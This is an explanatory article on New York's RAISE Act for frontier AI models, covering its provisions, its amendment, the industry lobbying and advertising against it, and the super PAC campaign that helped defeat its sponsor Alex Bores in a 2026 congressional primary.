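# Industry opposition to New York's RAISE Act and the campaign against its sponsor, Alex Bores

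## The RAISE Act, its sponsor and its opponents

The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, is a New York law that places safety and reporting duties on the companies that build the most powerful artificial intelligence models. The state legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. The rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027. California was the only US state to enact a comparable law earlier.

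Technology investors and trade groups lobbied and advertised against the RAISE Act. A political network funded mostly by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife then made the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, its first target. It spent about $8 million against him when he ran for Congress, and he narrowly lost the Democratic primary in June 2026.

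The claims that the industry gutted the law, defeated its sponsor and scared off legislators elsewhere each need separate evidence. Hochul might have rewritten the bill without any lobbying, and Bores might have lost a crowded primary without any hostile advertising. Those legislators may or may not have drawn a lesson from his defeat.

### What the June bill required

The RAISE Act has two versions. Both houses passed the first, the June bill, in June 2025, and the amended act replaced it in March 2026. Most of the fighting was over the June bill, whose official print is the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

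The bill was aimed at frontier models, meaning the largest and most expensive AI models. A model counted as one only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and the computing for that training cost more than $100 million. The cost covered only the final training run, at average published US cloud prices, and excluded salaries and failed experiments. The machine-written summary on BillTrack50's *NY S06953*, a bill-tracking page, presents the two tests as alternatives, but the bill in effect required both, which makes for a much narrower law.

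The definition of a frontier model also covered some models made by distillation, a technique in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one, or on its outputs, so that the smaller model gains similar abilities at far lower cost. The smaller model qualified if the larger one was a frontier model and the computing for the smaller one cost more than $5 million.

Many start-ups could reach the $5 million threshold, but the bill's duties applied only to a "large developer", a company that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on computing for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling another company's model would have made a frontier model but would have had no duties under the bill. The definition also excluded accredited universities to the extent that they were doing academic research.

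The other central term was critical harm, meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm also had to result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that, if a person did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A billion-dollar fraud by people who used a chatbot as a tool would not have qualified. If a person did the final damage, the harm counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable, and better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm.

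Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer had to:

- write and implement a "safety and security protocol" that described its protections against critical harm, its cybersecurity and its testing, and that named senior staff responsible for compliance;
- publish the protocol, with redactions for things like trade secrets, and send that copy to the state attorney general and the homeland security division, both of which could ask for a fuller one;
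- keep records of its safety tests in enough detail for an outsider to repeat them, for as long as the model stayed in use plus five years;
- put appropriate safeguards in place against an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

The bill also banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation for corporate clients, called the bill primarily a transparency measure in June 2025 and described the ban as covering models that the developer itself judged too risky. The bill's wording was stricter. It did not leave that judgment to the developer, so the attorney general could have gone to court over a release that the company's own assessment had cleared. The bill did not define "unreasonable". Its definition of "deploy" covered release to customers as well as a company's own use of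 a model, with exceptions for training, evaluation and legal compliance.

After deployment, a developer's main duty was to report safety incidents. It had 72 hours to tell the attorney general and the homeland security division, counting from when it learned of an incident or had good reason to believe that one had occurred. An event could qualify even if nobody had been harmed. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine what it does), a model acting without a user's request, a critical failure of the developer's controls, or unauthorised use would each count if it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

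The attorney general could sue for up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for any later one, and could ask a court for an injunction. The bill gave private citizens no right to sue. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been a tenth of the minimum a company had to spend on computing to count as a large developer.

### The sponsors and the governor

Bores, a Democrat, has represented the Upper East Side of Manhattan in the Assembly, the lower house of the legislature, since January 2023. He holds a master's degree in computer science from Georgia Tech, specialising in machine learning. From 2014 to 2019 he worked at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to government agencies and businesses. He says he left because he disagreed with its decision to renew a contract with ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. Bloomberg News later reported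 conflicting accounts of the departure, which Bores disputes, and his Palantir years became an issue in his congressional race.

Bores entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, in October 2025, four months after the RAISE Act passed. Jerry Nadler was giving up the seat, which is safely Democratic, so the primary would in effect decide the election. Bores's rivals included Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member; Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy; and George Conway, a lawyer.

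The bill's Senate sponsor was Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat. His press release, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (2025), likened the case for a safety plan to the case for seat belts and airbags. BillTrack50 lists 17 senators as sponsors, two of them Republicans. The Senate vote was nearly unanimous, according to *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, a report from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Any lobbying before June 2025 had little visible effect on that vote.

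This left most of the remaining leverage with Hochul, a Democrat due to seek re-election in November 2026. Much of it came from New York's procedure.

### How a New York bill becomes law

The state constitution gives the governor ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill that reaches her desk, or thirty if the legislature is out of session. But it sets no deadline for the legislature to send her the bill, as MultiState explained. By long custom, lawmakers hold a bill until the governor asks for it, and she may not ask for a controversial one until December. For example, the legislature passed a ban on non-compete clauses in June 2023, and Hochul requested the bill on 22 December and vetoed it.

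She can also agree to sign a bill on the condition that it is later changed. She negotiates the changes with the legislative leaders and the sponsor, signs the bill as it stands, and relies on the legislature to pass a second bill containing the changes early in the next session. New Yorkers call the second bill a chapter amendment, because each new law becomes a numbered chapter of the year's statutes. No rule forces the legislature to pass it, but MultiState knew of no legislature that had broken such a deal. The changes can range from correcting a date to drastically weakening the law. Sponsors tend to accept them because the alternative is a veto.

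Hochul has used chapter amendments more than any governor before her, on roughly one in seven of the bills that reached her, by MultiState's count. The RAISE Act's chapter amendment is therefore weak evidence of industry pressure on its own, and the size and direction of the changes matter more.

The RAISE Act passed both houses of the New York legislature on 12 June 2025 but did not reach Governor Hochul until December, according to the New York lawyers Mark Berman and Gabriel Oberfield. Their *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (2025) describes "vigorous negotiations" over the text. LegiPlex's tracking page, *New York Senate Bill S06953*, lists the bill as enrolled on 9 December, 180 days after passage. Hochul signed it ten days later.

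While the bill awaited Hochul's decision, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on 29 September, a lighter law on the same subject that gave her a text to work from. On 11 December President Trump issued an order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) noted that she signed only a week later, so signing any version of the bill meant going against the White House.

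Hochul objected in her approval message that the June bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The chapter amendment, which moved the law much closer to California's, was introduced on 6 January 2026, passed its second chamber on 11 March and was signed by Hochul on 27 March, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's text of the amendment repeals the June bill's article and replaces it with a new one.

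The June bill was to take effect on the ninetieth day after becoming law, which by a simple count was 19 March 2026. Hochul signed the replacement eight days later, so on paper the original duties, including the ban, may have applied for about a week. The replacement moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

### The opponents and their backers

Andreessen Horowitz, which invests heavily in AI companies, appears most often among the RAISE Act's opponents. It backed the American Innovators Network, a group of start-ups and investors that lobbied and advertised against the bill while it was pending. Other opponents included the AI Alliance, a consortium launched by IBM and Meta that has universities among its members. Tech:NYC, the trade association for New York's technology companies, stated its position most clearly after the signing, when it thanked Hochul for bringing the act largely into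 line with California's law and so reducing "patchwork policy" (Tech:NYC, 2025). Most opponents make this patchwork argument, that differing state laws burden companies and should give way to a single national rule.

Leading the Future, by contrast, works on elections, and it launched after the legislature passed the bill. In *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Fortune, 26 August 2025), Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that the network started with $100 million and planned to begin in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio. Besides Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman, its supporters included the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI company Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had earlier favoured a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI regulation. The US Senate dropped it that summer, which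 left states free to pursue bills like New York's.

Two political consultants, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, run the Leading the Future network. Vlasto has worked for the Democrats Chuck Schumer and Andrew Cuomo, while Moffatt ran digital campaigning for the Republican Mitt Romney and co-founded the consulting firm Targeted Victory. Vlasto also speaks for Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which in 2024 spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown in Ohio. Leading the Future hoped to do for AI what Fairshake had done for cryptocurrency. *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, lists the network's parts as Think Big for Democratic races, American Mission for Republican ones, and an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI. Leading the Future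 named Bores as its first target on 17 November 2025, when Hochul had not yet called for the RAISE Act to be sent to her.

The industry was divided. OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, both welcomed the act once Hochul had signed it, even though OpenAI's president was helping to fund the campaign against Bores. Anthropic also provided much of the money for Public First, a political network that favours stricter AI rules and spent in support of Bores.

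### What a super PAC may and may not do

In the 2025–26 election cycle, one person could give a congressional candidate's campaign at most $3,500 per election. Super PACs, a kind of political committee that grew out of two 2010 court decisions (*Citizens United v. FEC* and *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*), may raise unlimited sums from individuals, companies and unions and spend as much as they like. But they may not give money to candidates or plan their advertising with candidates' campaigns.

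In a race, a super PAC mostly makes independent expenditures, which pay for messages that openly urge voters to elect or defeat a named candidate and are not coordinated with any campaign. It must report this spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees campaign finance, within 48 hours once the total for a race reaches $10,000. In the last weeks before the vote, it must report within 24 hours once spending reaches $1,000.

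Under these rules, anyone can look up how much each committee spent on the Bores race, on what date, and whether for or against him. Donors' names come out later, in periodic reports, and donors to an affiliated non-profit such as Build American AI may never be disclosed. The rules also allow a super PAC funded by the AI industry to attack a candidate over immigration or taxes without mentioning AI. Lobbying on the bill falls under New York's separate disclosure system, so FEC filings don't show what anyone told the governor's office.

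### Dates

Micah Lasher won the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district on 23 June 2026, and Bores came second. CBS News projected Lasher's victory that night (*Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026), and the Democratic National Committee congratulated him (DNC, 2026). He was the Democratic nominee on general election day, when an agency reporter interviewed him (The Tribune, *Going to begin process of taking country back*, 2026).

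| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 5 March 2025 | Bores introduces the RAISE Act in the Assembly |
| 27 March 2025 | Gounardes introduces it in the Senate |
| 12 June 2025 | Both houses pass the June bill |
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches |
| 29 September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
| October 2025 | Bores announces his run for Congress |
| 17 November 2025 | Leading the Future names Bores as its first target |
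| 9 December 2025 | Tracking records show the bill as enrolled |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump issues his order on state AI laws |
| 19 December 2025 | Hochul signs the June bill, with changes agreed |
| 27 March 2026 | Hochul signs the chapter amendment |
| 23 June 2026 | Lasher beats Bores in the Democratic primary |
| 3 November 2026 | General election |
| 1 January 2027 | The amended act takes effect |

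## The arguments made against the bill, and the answers

Most objections to the RAISE Act concerned particular clauses, so anyone can check them against the text, but the text kept changing. The Senate printed the bill three times before the vote. Both earlier prints contained three provisions that the June bill left out: a yearly compliance audit by an outside firm, protection for employees who reported dangers, and a clause cancelling any contract in which a developer passed its liability on to customers. The New York State Senate still publishes the second print.

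Trade groups criticized the bill's audit requirement on 12 May 2025 in a joint letter to the legislative leaders, published as R Street's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). R Street is a free-market think tank, and its co-signers included Chamber of Progress, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), all of which represent technology companies. About thirty venture investors followed on 29 May with a letter published in Empire Report's *New York Investors Raise Concerns with AI Legislation* (2025). They argued that hardly any qualified AI auditors existed yet, so compulsory audits would delay releases and give an unproven profession power over products. Both letters were accurate about the audits, but the requirement had been removed from the bill by the time of the vote two weeks later. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would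 expand AI oversight* (2026) described a proposed second version of the act that would require independent, state-licensed audits.

Opponents continued to raise other objections after the clauses at issue had been removed. Five days after the bill passed, CCIA (2025) urged a veto because the bill "would eliminate the legal protections that developers currently use" to manage their risk. That objection fits the clause on contracts, which was no longer in the version passed in June.

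The joint letter also made claims that were not true of any version of the bill. The signers said the bill might require approval before a company could release a model, but no version gave officials that power. They also said that fines would rise with a company's headcount. This looks like a misreading of a $10,000 penalty that a company would owe to each employee it punished for speaking up. They were right that fines depended on computing budgets, at least in the first version, which set the maximum at 5% of a developer's total computing cost for frontier models, and 15% for repeat violations. The June version instead capped a first fine at $10 million, a lower limit for any developer that had spent more than $200 million on that computing.

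### Start-ups

Andreessen Horowitz's American Innovators Network built its public campaign around start-ups. It argued that small companies find paperwork harder to absorb than large ones, so a law covering both would push the small ones out of New York, or out of business, and leave the market to the incumbents. That argument is plausible, but it applies to the RAISE Act only if the bill covered small companies.

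On its campaign page, *Protect New York's Tech Economy*, the American Innovators Network acknowledged the $100 million threshold but said the sum built up over a company's whole life and included all of its research, "So every startup will eventually be covered." The network asks readers of the page to press Hochul for a veto, so the page dates from after the vote, when the text was settled. The network was right about the lifetime total, because the bill set no time limit on it, but wrong about the research, because the total included only the final training runs of frontier models.

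A start-up that spends $2 million on computing adds nothing to the running total, this year or in any later year, because it cannot make a frontier model. A model trained from scratch counts as one only if the run costs more than $100 million, and for a distilled model the floor is $5 million. A company that trains from scratch becomes a large developer with its first frontier model, since that model alone costs more than the total requires. The running total therefore matters only for companies that distil other people's models. If each of their models cost just over $5 million, they could make about nineteen before the bill's duties applied to them.

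The AI Alliance misread the act's $5 million figure, which was an exemption for cheaper distilled models. Its campaign page told readers that any developer spending more than $5 million on a frontier or distilled model had obligations under the act. The second print had counted every model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, whatever it cost. The June bill exempted those that cost $5 million or less, so a large developer could distil a small version of its own flagship for $3 million without triggering the duties for that version.

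The AI blogger Zvi, in *RTFB the RAISE Act*, made the same point about a warning on behalf of 9,000 start-ups: none of them would have had to do anything. That is true of ordinary start-ups, but not necessarily of very rich ones. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gave the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which probably runs very large training jobs without earning revenue. The June bill would have covered it if its runs were as large as outsiders suppose. Most of California's SB 53 would not cover it, because most of that law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

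The network also circulated a memo among legislators warning that teachers and domestic violence services could face legal trouble for using AI tools, according to City & State's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills*. The memo attacked several AI bills together. The RAISE Act, at least, put no duties on people who merely use a model.

The network also argued that the bill duplicated safeguards many AI developers already had. If so, compliance would have been cheap for the companies it covered, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the bill would crush anyone.

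A better version of the argument is that the bill could hurt start-ups even if it doesn't cover them. Many start-ups build on models that large developers give away, and they would suffer if the bill made those developers stop.

### Open models and other people's misuse

An open model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. The AI Alliance (2025) wrote to the legislative leaders about such models two days before the vote. Its reasoning was roughly this:

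- Once the weights are public, the developer cannot see or control what people do with them.
- The bill would make the developer answer for what they do.
- A developer in that position will withhold the model, or forbid New Yorkers to use it.
- So the bill would act as a "de facto ban" on large open models, and New York companies would pay more for worse tools.

The case against the bill is weakest in its claim that developers would answer for other people's conduct. Patrick Hedger (2025), in *Veto Request*, a letter to Hochul on behalf of NetChoice, compared this to holding a carmaker liable when a driver speeds. But only the attorney general could sue under the bill, and only when a developer broke its own duties. The developer could still argue in court that someone else was responsible. Hedger also objected to punishing developers for "unforeseen, creative misuses by bad actors", but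 the June bill already excluded misuse that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The industry's complaint would have been fair against the much looser second print, which required only that the developer's activities had made the harm substantially easier or more likely.

Carmakers aren't held responsible when drivers speed, but they do have to install seat belts. The seat belt requirement, which Gounardes himself used as a comparison, is closer to what the bill did.

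The AI Alliance was also wrong or partly wrong about some details. It said open developers would have to monitor everyone downstream to report incidents within 72 hours, but the bill imposed no duty to monitor, and the clock started only once the developer had good reason to believe an incident had occurred. It also said the bill had no exception for research or internal use, but the bill exempted training and evaluation, though not other internal use.

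Even so, the bill would have been harder on open developers. A large developer would have had to test whether its model could cause critical harm after someone modified it, combined it with other software or used it to create another frontier model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block many such changes, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights can do none of this, so it would have only one chance, before release, to judge the model's risk with its safeguards removed. The threat to withhold a model from New York is also more believable from a company that gives its model away, since it would lose little revenue there.

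Whether that amounts to a ban depends on how dangerous open models are and how strictly a court would read the bill. If a model without safeguards could help someone kill a hundred people, the bill was meant to stop its release. Otherwise, the developer could publish it if willing to rely on its own judgment that the model posed no "unreasonable risk".

### The "unreasonable risk" standard

The opponents' strongest argument was that the bill's standards were too vague. Hedger pointed out that a developer's compliance would depend on the phrases "unreasonable risk", "reasonably foreseeable", "reasonable protections" and "appropriately reduce". He argued that developers cannot know in advance what a court will find reasonable, so they will either spend heavily on legal caution or stay away from New York.

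The bill's wording supports him. The June version defined critical harm with numbers but didn't specify how probable a harm had to be for the risk to be unreasonable, so it was unclear whether a 1-in-1,000 chance of a billion-dollar loss would have qualified. It also had no safe harbour, meaning a recognised standard that developers could follow to be sure they had complied. Hochul made much the same complaint in her approval message, though that alone doesn't show that she took it from NetChoice.

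Ranjit Singh of the research institute Data & Society offered a fair answer when he told Transformer that much would depend on how the attorney general read the word "reasonable", which is a common issue in many laws. Negligence law has long relied on the word, but courts worked out its meaning through thousands of cases about car crashes and faulty products, none of which involved a frontier model. The first few AI companies taken to court would have paid the legal costs of establishing what it meant for them.

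Some critics of the standard described other parts of the bill carelessly. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* put the threshold for critical harm at 100 million injured people, when the bill set it at 100. American Innovators Network's campaign page *Stop the RAISE Act* called the definition of critical harm vague, although it was one of the more precise terms in the bill.

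Bores told IAPP that the bill largely copied voluntary commitments that large AI companies had made to the Biden administration and at the 2024 Seoul summit but had not kept. "We're holding them to even less than what they promised," he said. This is a good answer to the claim that the duties were impossible, but a weaker one to the complaint about vagueness, because a company can interpret its own promise as it likes without risking a $10 million fine.

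Hedger also argued that requiring companies to publish a protocol on reducing critical harm would compel speech, which the First Amendment restricts. He compared it to a California requirement that businesses give their opinion on the potential harms of their products, which the federal appeals court for the western states treated as compelled speech in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). That ruling doesn't bind the federal courts in New York, which belong to a different circuit. Much of the protocol would have described tests and security measures, and a requirement to describe those is easier to defend than a demand for opinions. The objection applies almost as well to California's SB 53, which also makes companies publish their safety policies.

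### The patchwork argument

NetChoice put the patchwork argument first in its veto request. Hedger wrote that AI services work the same way in every state, so differing and perhaps contradictory state laws would make compliance unmanageable and put New York companies at a disadvantage. The claim about New York companies doesn't follow, because a Californian company selling in New York would have had the same duties as a local one. The bill applied to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state.

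The signers of the joint letter said the bill would reach developers with no direct business ties to New York and so make the state a "de facto national regulator". The bill's scope clause did require some link to the state, but a model that anyone can reach over the internet almost automatically has one, so their practical point stands. The objection fits oddly with the patchwork argument, though, because if one state's law in effect governs the whole country, companies have one set of rules to follow.

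The patchwork argument was much better in December 2025 than in June, when NetChoice wrote. In June there was no patchwork, because New York's bill would have been the first state law on frontier models. California's governor then signed SB 53 in September. If Hochul had signed the June bill unchanged after that, the same companies would have faced two laws with different tests for who was covered. They would have had 72 hours to report an incident in New York and 15 days in California, and only New York would have banned releases that carried an unreasonable risk.

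Neither sponsor argued that state law was ideal. Bores told Transformer that a federal law would be best but that "the optimal version is one that exists", and Gounardes said Congress could not "legislate its way out of a paper bag". The disagreement was therefore partly about whether Congress would act soon. If it would, a New York law would only complicate matters, but otherwise waiting would mean having no rules at all. The moratorium that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI had favoured would have blocked state laws without replacing them with a national one.

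States can also reduce the problem by copying one another, as New York eventually did with California's law. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, described the differences between the two laws as minor but meaningful and stressed their "overwhelming convergence". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* still described New York's law as "another unique state standard", partly because the state kept its 72-hour deadline.

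### Foreign models and China

The AI Alliance also told legislators that the amount of computing used to train a model is a poor proxy for its danger, because developers keep getting more capability out of less computing. It argued that a law based on computing and cost would burden well-funded American companies and miss smaller foreign ones with equally capable models.

The bill applied to companies of any nationality. A Chinese company that spent more than $100 million on a final training run and offered the model in New York would have had the same duties as OpenAI, although the attorney general might have struggled to collect a fine from it. But the AI Alliance was right that the bill left a gap, because a laboratory that trained a dangerous model for $20 million would have had no duties, wherever it was based. The distillation clause did little to close this gap, because it applied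 only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total.

To close the gap, legislators would have had to lower the spending threshold or replace it with a test of what a model can do. Either change would have brought in more small companies, and opponents were complaining that the bill already covered too many. The AI Alliance also passed over a practical advantage of a spending threshold, which is that a company knows what a training run will cost before it starts but can only measure what the model can do afterwards.

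Opponents also made the broader claim that America would lose ground to its rivals. Hedger warned of "ceding American leadership in the most important technology of our time" while other nations governed AI more pragmatically, though his only example of a bad approach was the European Union's. The argument holds only if the bill would have slowed American laboratories enough to matter, and the letters from NetChoice, the trade groups, the investors and the AI Alliance contain no estimate of how long it would have delayed a release or what compliance would have cost. Most of the bill's duties were to write, publish and keep documents, which several large developers were already doing in some form. The ban on risky releases could have caused real delays, but only where the developer or the attorney general thought a model might contribute to a catastrophe.

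The job figures used against the bill were counts of existing jobs, not estimates of how many the bill would eliminate. The AI Alliance ran advertisements from 23 November titled "The RAISE Act will stifle job growth", which referred to 400,000 high-tech jobs, according to The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged*. That is the size of the whole sector. The AI Alliance's campaign page put AI and AI-related jobs in New York City at just over 40,000.

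### Support for the bill

According to a tally whose author and period are unclear, 73 of the 79 letters that legislators received about the bill supported it. Even if the tally is right, it counts the joint letter with nine signers and the investors' letter with about thirty names as one letter each. It is decent evidence that the supporters were well organised, but it doesn't reliably show how many people or companies took either side.

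Transformer listed labour groups, some start-ups and investors, and AI researchers including Geoffrey Hinton as supporters of the bill. In a newspaper article, *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI*, Bores and the union leader Wayne Spence (2025) presented the bill as "commonsense rules" for the most powerful AI. In a letter to Hochul on 12 December, published by Tech Oversight (2025), a group of parents asked her to sign the bill as passed. Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media.

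The American Innovators Network, which opposed the bill, said the bill would do little for children. The group had read it correctly, because a chatbot that harmed one child would have fallen far below the threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries.

The best-known figure is that 84% of New Yorkers supported the act and 8% opposed it. Matthew Shelter, the head of Beacon Research, published it three days before the vote in *84% of New Yorkers Support RAISE Act; Hochul's Approval Surges* (2025). His firm interviewed 1,002 registered voters online between 15 and 20 May. He reported support of 87% among Democrats, 82% among Republicans and 71% among unaffiliated voters, and 64% said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who backed the bill.

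Shelter did not name a client, but his article is labeled "sponsored content", so somebody probably paid to place it. He mentions past work for the Assembly Democrats' campaign committee and for large unions. The Petition Site's *Ask Governor Hochul to sign the RAISE Act* describes the act almost word for word as Shelter does. That suggests the bill's advocates shared a source, but it doesn't identify who paid for the poll.

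More importantly, he did not print the question either. In his article he described the act as a way to keep New Yorkers safe by making companies test for catastrophic risks "like disruptions to our power grid or automated criminal activity". If respondents heard something similar, with no mention of costs or objections, 84% is about what one would expect. Few of them can have known the bill beforehand. The text was also still changing during the interviews, and the investors were objecting to the audits nine days after the interviews ended.

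The racial breakdown is also a little strange. Shelter reported support of 90% among white voters, 97% among Black voters and 79% among Hispanic voters. White and Black voters make up well over half of the state's electorate, so the 84% total implies that support was much lower among everyone else. The poll is good evidence that voters like the idea of safety tests for AI, but it can't show that they preferred the June bill to the version Hochul signed. The petition's wording, that 84% support the bill's "goals", is more accurate.

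### Where the companies stood

Bores told Transformer that he gave the leading AI companies an early draft around autumn 2024 and a second that December, before he introduced the bill. He said some groups responded in detail, while others, particularly "venture capital groups in California", declined to suggest changes and later spent money to kill the bill. The American Innovators Network did not reply to Transformer's requests for comment.

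OpenAI and Anthropic signed none of the letters discussed here against the June bill, and both supported the act once Hochul had signed it. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said that the New York and California laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". Their support came after Hochul had proposed replacing the text with one nearly identical to SB 53, according to sources quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). It therefore shows that they could accept California's rules in New York, but not that they would have accepted the ban on risky releases.

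Meta's opposition is visible mainly through the AI Alliance, which it launched with IBM. Google's position is less clear. Meta and Google both belong to NetChoice and CCIA, which asked for a veto, but a trade association's letter doesn't show that every member agreed with it, and neither company signed the letters itself. Unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, neither publicly welcomed the act after it was signed.

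Venture investors disagreed about the bill. A group that wrote in May praised its aim, asked legislators to reconsider the audits and liability rules, and offered to help with drafting. Ten of the signers were from the New York firm Union Square Ventures. The legislature removed the audits and narrowed liability before the vote, but one signer, Ron Conway, later supported Leading the Future anyway.

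Andreessen Horowitz's side changed its tone the most. In its memo to legislators, the American Innovators Network supported "thoughtful regulation of genuinely high-risk AI applications" but opposed the bills on offer, and over the summer it campaigned for a veto. After Hochul signed the act, the network's executive director, Vanessa Day, said in the *AIN Statement on RAISE Act* that the network shared the act's intent and appreciated the governor's amendments. She still objected that the act added to a patchwork of state rules "for small developers to navigate", though neither version of it put duties on a developer that had never trained a frontier model.

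## Lobbying and advertising before the governor's decision

Besides writing letters, opponents of the RAISE Act hired lobbyists and bought advertisements, and part of that spending is public. New York requires lobbyists and their clients to report to the state's Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government. Google and Meta publish archives of political advertisements, with estimates of what the advertisers spent. The sums reporters found in these records are small by the standards of New York politics, but the records don't cover the private talks in which Hochul's office settled the final text.

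### Lobbyists

Within a week of the legislature's adjournment on 17 June 2025, technology groups were asking Governor Hochul to veto the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Gov. Hochul Pressed by Industry to Block Tech Safety Bills* (2025). They also wanted her to block a bill restricting how businesses use health data and another requiring online platforms with "addictive" features to warn their users. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network, which had lobbied the legislature without success, were still pressing her in November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

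Transformer found in state disclosure records that the American Innovators Network had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 with lobbying firms in 2025, for work in Albany, the state capital, and elsewhere in New York. One of the firms, J Strategies, agreed to provide "hyperlocal activation services", which meant recruiting people to "champion responsible AI" and carrying out "grassroots mobilization" through social media, online petitions and community outreach.

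The San Francisco Public Press called this an astroturf campaign, one that passes off paid support as spontaneous. It attributed the campaign to Leading the Future, but the phrase it quoted about championing responsible AI comes from the American Innovators Network's contract.

The contract shows that the network paid J Strategies to find supporters, but not how many it found or whether they were sincere. The bill's advocates organised people too. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) and ParentsTogether put together the December letter to Hochul, which more than 150 parents signed.

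Large companies also lobbied, and a handful had raised their spending on AI policy in New York since 2023, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), which drew on state filings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). The second report is the most direct evidence that the two companies lobbied on such bills themselves as well as through their trade associations, though it doesn't show what they asked for.

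Anthropic registered to lobby in New York for the first time in July 2025, a month after the bill passed, and praised the act in December. In California, it had spent $200,000 on lobbying over SB 53 and eventually endorsed the bill, according to the San Francisco Public Press. AI companies' lobbying should therefore not all be counted as opposition.

### Did opponents spend millions?

On the day Hochul signed the act, Bores and Gounardes said in a press release, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (New York State Senate, 2025), that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists had "spent millions" trying to defeat or weaken it. The release does not break down the spending.

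The published figures fall well short of that. The American Innovators Network's contracts and its Google and Facebook advertisements, plus the AI Alliance's advertisements, come to roughly $400,000. The true sum may be lower, because the J Strategies contract covered social media work and some of the advertising money may have passed through it and been counted twice. That could be why Transformer put the network's total at "at least $300,000", although the network's contracts and advertisements add up to more than $350,000.

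Spending by Alphabet, Meta and others would raise the total, but the state's annual figures limit how much each could have added. City & State's *NY lobbyists raked in a record $384.8 million last year* (2026) ranks the ten clients that spent the most on lobbying state and city governments in 2025. The Coalition for New York's Future, a business group, came first with $3.6 million, and a property developer came tenth with $1.8 million. None of the AI developers or the groups that fought the RAISE Act made the top ten, so if their filings are accurate, each spent at most about $1.8 million on all its New York lobbying that year.

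Spending on the RAISE Act alone could still have reached the millions, but only if several companies each spent a large part of their New York budgets on it. The sponsors may also have been counting the money that Leading the Future had raised, most of which it had not yet spent. They have not documented their claim.

Gounardes told Transformer that he hadn't seen lobbying this intense since social media companies fought his bill on children's online safety two years earlier. He had a stake in the RAISE Act, but he had been through both fights. A quarter of a million dollars also buys more lobbying on one bill than it would across a company's whole agenda.

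### Advertisements

The advertising records give sums for three campaigns about the bill.

| Advertiser | Where | Period | Spending | Audience | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American Innovators Network | Google | Late June to early October 2025 | Almost $60,000 | Shown more than 6 million times | Transformer |
| American Innovators Network | Facebook | Start of June to early August 2025 | $57,000 to almost $70,000 | Shown about 2 million times | Transformer |
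| AI Alliance | Meta's platforms | From 23 November 2025, for about a month | Probably $17,000 to $25,000 | Perhaps more than 2 million people | The Verge |

The Google advertisements cost about one cent per showing and the Facebook ones about three cents. The same person can see an advertisement more than once, so six million showings could mean six million people who each saw it once, or 600,000 who saw it ten times. The AI Alliance's figure is an estimate of people, so it can't be compared directly with the other two.

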